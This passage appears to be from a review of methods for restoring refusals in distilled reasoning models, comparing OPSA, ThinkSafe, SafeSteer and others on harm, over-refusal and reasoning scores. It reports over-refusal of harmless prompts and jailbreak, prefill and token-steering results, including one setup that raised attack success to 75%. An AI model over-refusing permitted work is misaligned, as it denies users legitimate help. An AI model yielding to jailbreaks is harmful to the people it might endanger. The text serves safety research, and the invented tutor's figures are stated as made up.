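Zhang and colleagues deleted R1's compliant answers instead of its refusals, so $s_c$ was zero. They also included no harmless prompts on which refusing would have raised the loss. A student could therefore fit the data perfectly by refusing everything. The team itself suspects that the lack of harmless data is the cause.

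Adding ordinary harmless tasks would only partly fix this, because a student could still refuse any request that contains an alarming word, as in the 2023 experiment with added safety examples. Including harmless prompts worded like harmful ones prevents the student from relying on such words alone.

Students trained on STAR-1 also showed signs of refusing harmless prompts, so the team tested adding harmless examples to the data. GPT-4o rewrote the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, R1 answered them, and filtering left 915. Adding all 915 made the mixture 48% harmless. Averaged over two students, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts they did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. Safe answers to harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning scores rose by about a point.

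Nearly doubling the dataset removed less than a third of the wrongful refusals and lost some of the safety. That may still be a good trade for a public chatbot, which gets many more innocent questions than harmful ones. But the result suggests that a one-to-one mixture is not enough by itself, at least with a thousand examples.

### Correcting answers that the student wrote

A student that learns to refuse from R1's traces also has to learn to write like R1, which may be one source of the safety tax. *ThinkSafe* avoids this imitation by having the student write its own examples. The student answers harmful prompts with an added instruction to refuse, Llama-Guard removes the unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction.

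Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that a mismatch remains because the examples, though in the student's own style, are fixed text that it might never write without the instruction. Their method, OPSA, corrects whatever the student actually writes.

The student first answers a prompt with no added instruction. A frozen copy of the same model, which acts as the teacher, then reads the prompt and the student's answer, along with an instruction *c* that the student can't see. For a harmful prompt, *c* tells the copy to refuse briefly and do nothing else. For a harmless one, it tells the copy to answer directly and not to refuse. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. With $p_0$ for the frozen copy, the loss is

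$$L(\theta)=\sum_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\left(p_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

In practice the team averaged this divergence with the one in the opposite direction, which gave slightly more harmful answers but fewer wrongful refusals.

Where the copy and the student already agree, the loss is close to zero and training changes little. Fu and colleagues measured the disagreement on 500 answers that a small Qwen3 model gave to harmful prompts. It peaked within the first ten tokens, faded after about 30, and was especially large on words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The correction therefore falls mostly on the decision to refuse. SFT weights every token of a long refusal equally, so much of its training goes into text that doesn't affect that decision. The instruction for harmless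 prompts should limit over-refusal.

The team compared three methods using prompts from the same source, updating all parameters each time. This is the fairest comparison available for R1 students. Harm is the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks, over-refusal is the average on two, and reasoning is the average on five.

| Student | Method | Harm | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
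| R1 1.5B | none | 73.3% | 0.7% | 61.2% |
| R1 1.5B | SafeChain | 51.1% | 2.6% | 59.8% |
| R1 1.5B | ThinkSafe | 42.0% | 13.9% | 57.6% |
| R1 1.5B | OPSA | 32.3% | 6.3% | 60.9% |
| R1 8B | none | 54.8% | 0.3% | 73.0% |
| R1 8B | SafeChain | 34.4% | 1.1% | 69.5% |
| R1 8B | ThinkSafe | 10.0% | 8.0% | 71.1% |
| R1 8B | OPSA | 8.8% | 4.1% | 71.8% |

OPSA made both students the least harmful and preserved the most reasoning ability. It over-refused about half as often as ThinkSafe, except on Qwen3-1.7B, where it over-refused more than twice as often. It also needed few harmful prompts. On the R1 1.5B student, OPSA beat ThinkSafe on a combined safety score in 22 of 24 mixtures, which contained 8 to 128 harmful prompts and one to ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. This is useful to developers who can collect as many harmless prompts as they want but only a handful of good harmful ones.

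OPSA can only bring out an ability to refuse that the student already has. The R1 students are promising because they refused nearly everything when Jiang and colleagues gave them an empty trace. To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues measured how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. For the R1 1.5B student, three instructions did so on 9%, 35% and 54% of harmful prompts. After training with each instruction, the student gave harmful answers to 76%, 40% and 35% of HarmBench prompts, respectively.

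Their own figures show a matching rise in over-refusal, although they report none. The same student wrongly refused 4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after training with the weakest instruction and about 17% after training with either of the others. The best-performing instruction also forbids the copy to offer a safer or educational version of what the user asked for. A student trained this way will probably be blunt with borderline prompts, where a partial answer is often best.

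The restored refusals work well against some attacks and poorly against others. When the team supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the 8B student's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.4% after OPSA, compared with 8.2% after ThinkSafe and 26.6% before either. Against human-written jailbreaks, the ASR was 20.9% after OPSA, about twice the 10.8% after ThinkSafe. At least one of those jailbreaks still worked for 98.7% of the harmful requests. Llama-Guard also filtered the ThinkSafe data and graded the main safety tests, so any blind spots it has would affect both.

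### Training on fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) confines the correction to a tiny part of the vocabulary. The teacher is a copy of the student with the refusal direction added to its activations at one layer. This steered copy refuses almost anything, even a question about an easy way to clean a showerhead, so a student that imitated it fully would be useless.

To find the tokens that matter, the team had the steered copy answer 160 harmless prompts eight times each and looked at the first five to seven tokens of every answer. At each position, the 200 tokens whose log-probability had risen most over the unsteered model received a vote. The 50 tokens with the most votes formed the set *S*, which included words such as "Sorry" and "illegal". The student then wrote eight answers to each of just 100 harmful prompts, with this loss at every position:

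$$\sum_{v\in S} p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\text{steered}}(v)}$$

The loss leaves out all the other tokens, so it has little direct effect on how the student writes code or mathematics. When the team applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead, Llama-3.2-3B's average score on a mathematics test and a programming test fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

SafeSteer cut the average attack success rate on seven benchmarks from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. General scores stayed within a point of their original values when the models ran without random sampling. With ordinary sampling, Llama-3.2-3B lost 4.5 points, more than the phrase "minimal degradation" in the paper's abstract suggests.

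The evidence on over-refusal is limited. The trained students readily answered 805 ordinary instructions, but Li and colleagues did not report a test on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. RealSafe-R1's students, also trained only on harmful prompts, wrongly refused prompts of this kind. SafeSteer's much smaller intervention may well avoid that problem, and a run on XSTest would show whether it does.

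The method can also make a model much less safe. When the team chose the 50 tokens from the unsteered model's answers, most were formatting tokens such as paragraph breaks, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ASR on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%. All four models in the main tests were instruct models that already refused well. An R1 student often settles on refusing or complying in the first sentence of its trace, so it would probably need a different set of tokens.

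### The gap after deliberative alignment

A bigger or safer teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models, mostly distilled from R1, as teachers for six instruct models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training prompts were STAR-1's full pool of 41,000. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to those prompts, but their students' safety did not follow the same order. Teacher size mattered more for general ability. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on traces from the 1.5B model distilled from R1 roughly halved its score on general tests.

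The trained students were also inconsistent. On many harmful prompts where a single answer was unsafe, more than half of eight further samples were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generate eight answers and choose among them. They run each answer *y* through both the trained student and the model it started from, and compare the two models' activations at the last token, $h_\theta(y)$ and $h_0(y)$. The answer with the lowest cosine similarity wins:

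$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\;\cos\left(h_\theta(y),\,h_0(y)\right)$$

Unsafe answers tended to have higher similarity, as if the student had returned to its earlier behaviour. Averaged over 42 pairs of teacher and student, the rule produced a relative reduction in ASR of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. It also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, which are substantial losses, and it requires generating eight answers and running a second model.

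The rule assumes that training made the student safer than the model it started from. An instruct model distilled on harmless harvested data has usually become less safe. Choosing the answer least like the original model's could then favour the unsafe one, so a developer should restore the refusals before using this rule.

### Which shortage each correction repairs

For a developer who deleted refusals but still has the raw log, it is simpler to put them back. Adding a small safety set is a poor substitute. In the earlier example of a partly cleaned log, the filter left 250 refusals and 5,000 compliant answers to similar borderline requests. Adding 1,000 new refusals of the same kind would raise the share of refusals to 20%, well short of the original 50%.

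Nobody in these studies trained a student on data with deleted refusals and then tried to repair the student. The R1 students most closely resemble a case of prompt selection, so the table's entries for deletion are inferred from how each method works.

| Correction | Shortage it should repair | Main cost | Tested after further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | prompt selection, weakly | 40,000 teacher answers for a small gain | no |
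| STAR-1 with look-alikes | prompt selection; deletion only if few contrary examples remain | some over-refusal | no |
| RealSafe-R1 | prompt selection; perhaps deletion | severe over-refusal, especially in small students | no |
| OPSA | both, if the student can still refuse when told to | some over-refusal; access to the student's weights | no |
| SafeSteer | both, if the refusal direction still works | general ability in some settings; untested on look-alikes | no |
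| Choosing among eight answers | neither, since it leaves the student unchanged | eight answers, a second model and lower scores | yes |

OPSA and SafeSteer have an advantage when refusals have been deleted from the training data, because they move the student towards a teacher that refuses, however many examples taught the student to comply. Measures that need fewer resources, such as using non-chat templates and removing boundary answers, limit damage during distillation but don't supply the missing refusals.

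The last column is the weakest part of the evidence. Pathmanathan and Huang found that their rule still reduced ASR by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning, but Llama-Guard supplied the reward, so that training was also meant to make the students safer. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve mathematics or programming, with rewards that don't measure refusals. No published evidence shows that a model trained on STAR-1 will keep refusing harmful requests after such a stage, but developers can avoid this uncertainty by training on the safety data last.

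Reinforcement learning can also include safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes safety training that uses rewards software can verify and mixes in harmless data to limit over-refusal. The team applied it to the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and mainly tested the model's responses to malicious prompts and the safety of its reasoning.

### A Distillation Loss Statement

Many of these problems were discovered only because outside researchers tested models after their release. Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a Distillation Loss Statement, a short account of what the student kept, what it lost and why the losses are acceptable. The table fills in the template's eight items for an invented student, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics tutor, and all the figures are made up. In this example, the developer trained an instruct model on 100,000 harvested solutions, then on 1,000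 reasoned refusals and 1,000 harmless look-alikes.

| Item | Entry for the invented tutor |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Helps pupils aged 11 to 16 with mathematics in a school's chat window, where they can type anything |
| Primary metric | MATH-500: teacher 96%, student 91% |
| Critical capabilities beyond the metric | Refusing dangerous requests; noticing when a problem lacks information |
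| Preservation targets | The teacher's refusals, and its requests for missing details |
| Stress distributions | 300 harmful requests, plain and with jailbreaks; 250 harmless look-alikes; 200 problems with a number removed |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | ASR 4% on plain requests (teacher 1%) and 38% with jailbreaks (teacher 6%); over-refusal 9% (teacher 3%); abstains on 45% of incomplete problems (teacher 80%); languages other than English not tested |
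| Accepted losses or intended divergences | The developer accepts the over-refusal, because few mathematics questions sound dangerous. The tutor declines to write essays by design |
| Deployment implication | The school needs a separate filter against jailbreaks, and teachers should warn pupils that the tutor may "solve" impossible problems |

A statement like this does not restore refusals, but it would make it harder to present a score of 91% on MATH-500 as proof that the student kept everything important. Wang sets no thresholds because a loss that is acceptable in a creative-writing assistant may be unacceptable in a medical one. He also accepts that a narrow, low-risk tool needs only a brief statement, and that a closed teacher limits what a developer can measure. But anyone who can harvest a teacher's answers can also send it a few hundred borderline prompts and record what it refuses.

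The proposal lets the developer choose the critical capabilities, and the developer may leave refusal out. It also compares the student only with its teacher. When the student began as an instruct model, readers need that model's scores too. The tutor's 38% ASR with jailbreaks is 32 points above the teacher's 6%, but if the instruct model had started at 30%, distillation and the later safety training would together have added only eight points.
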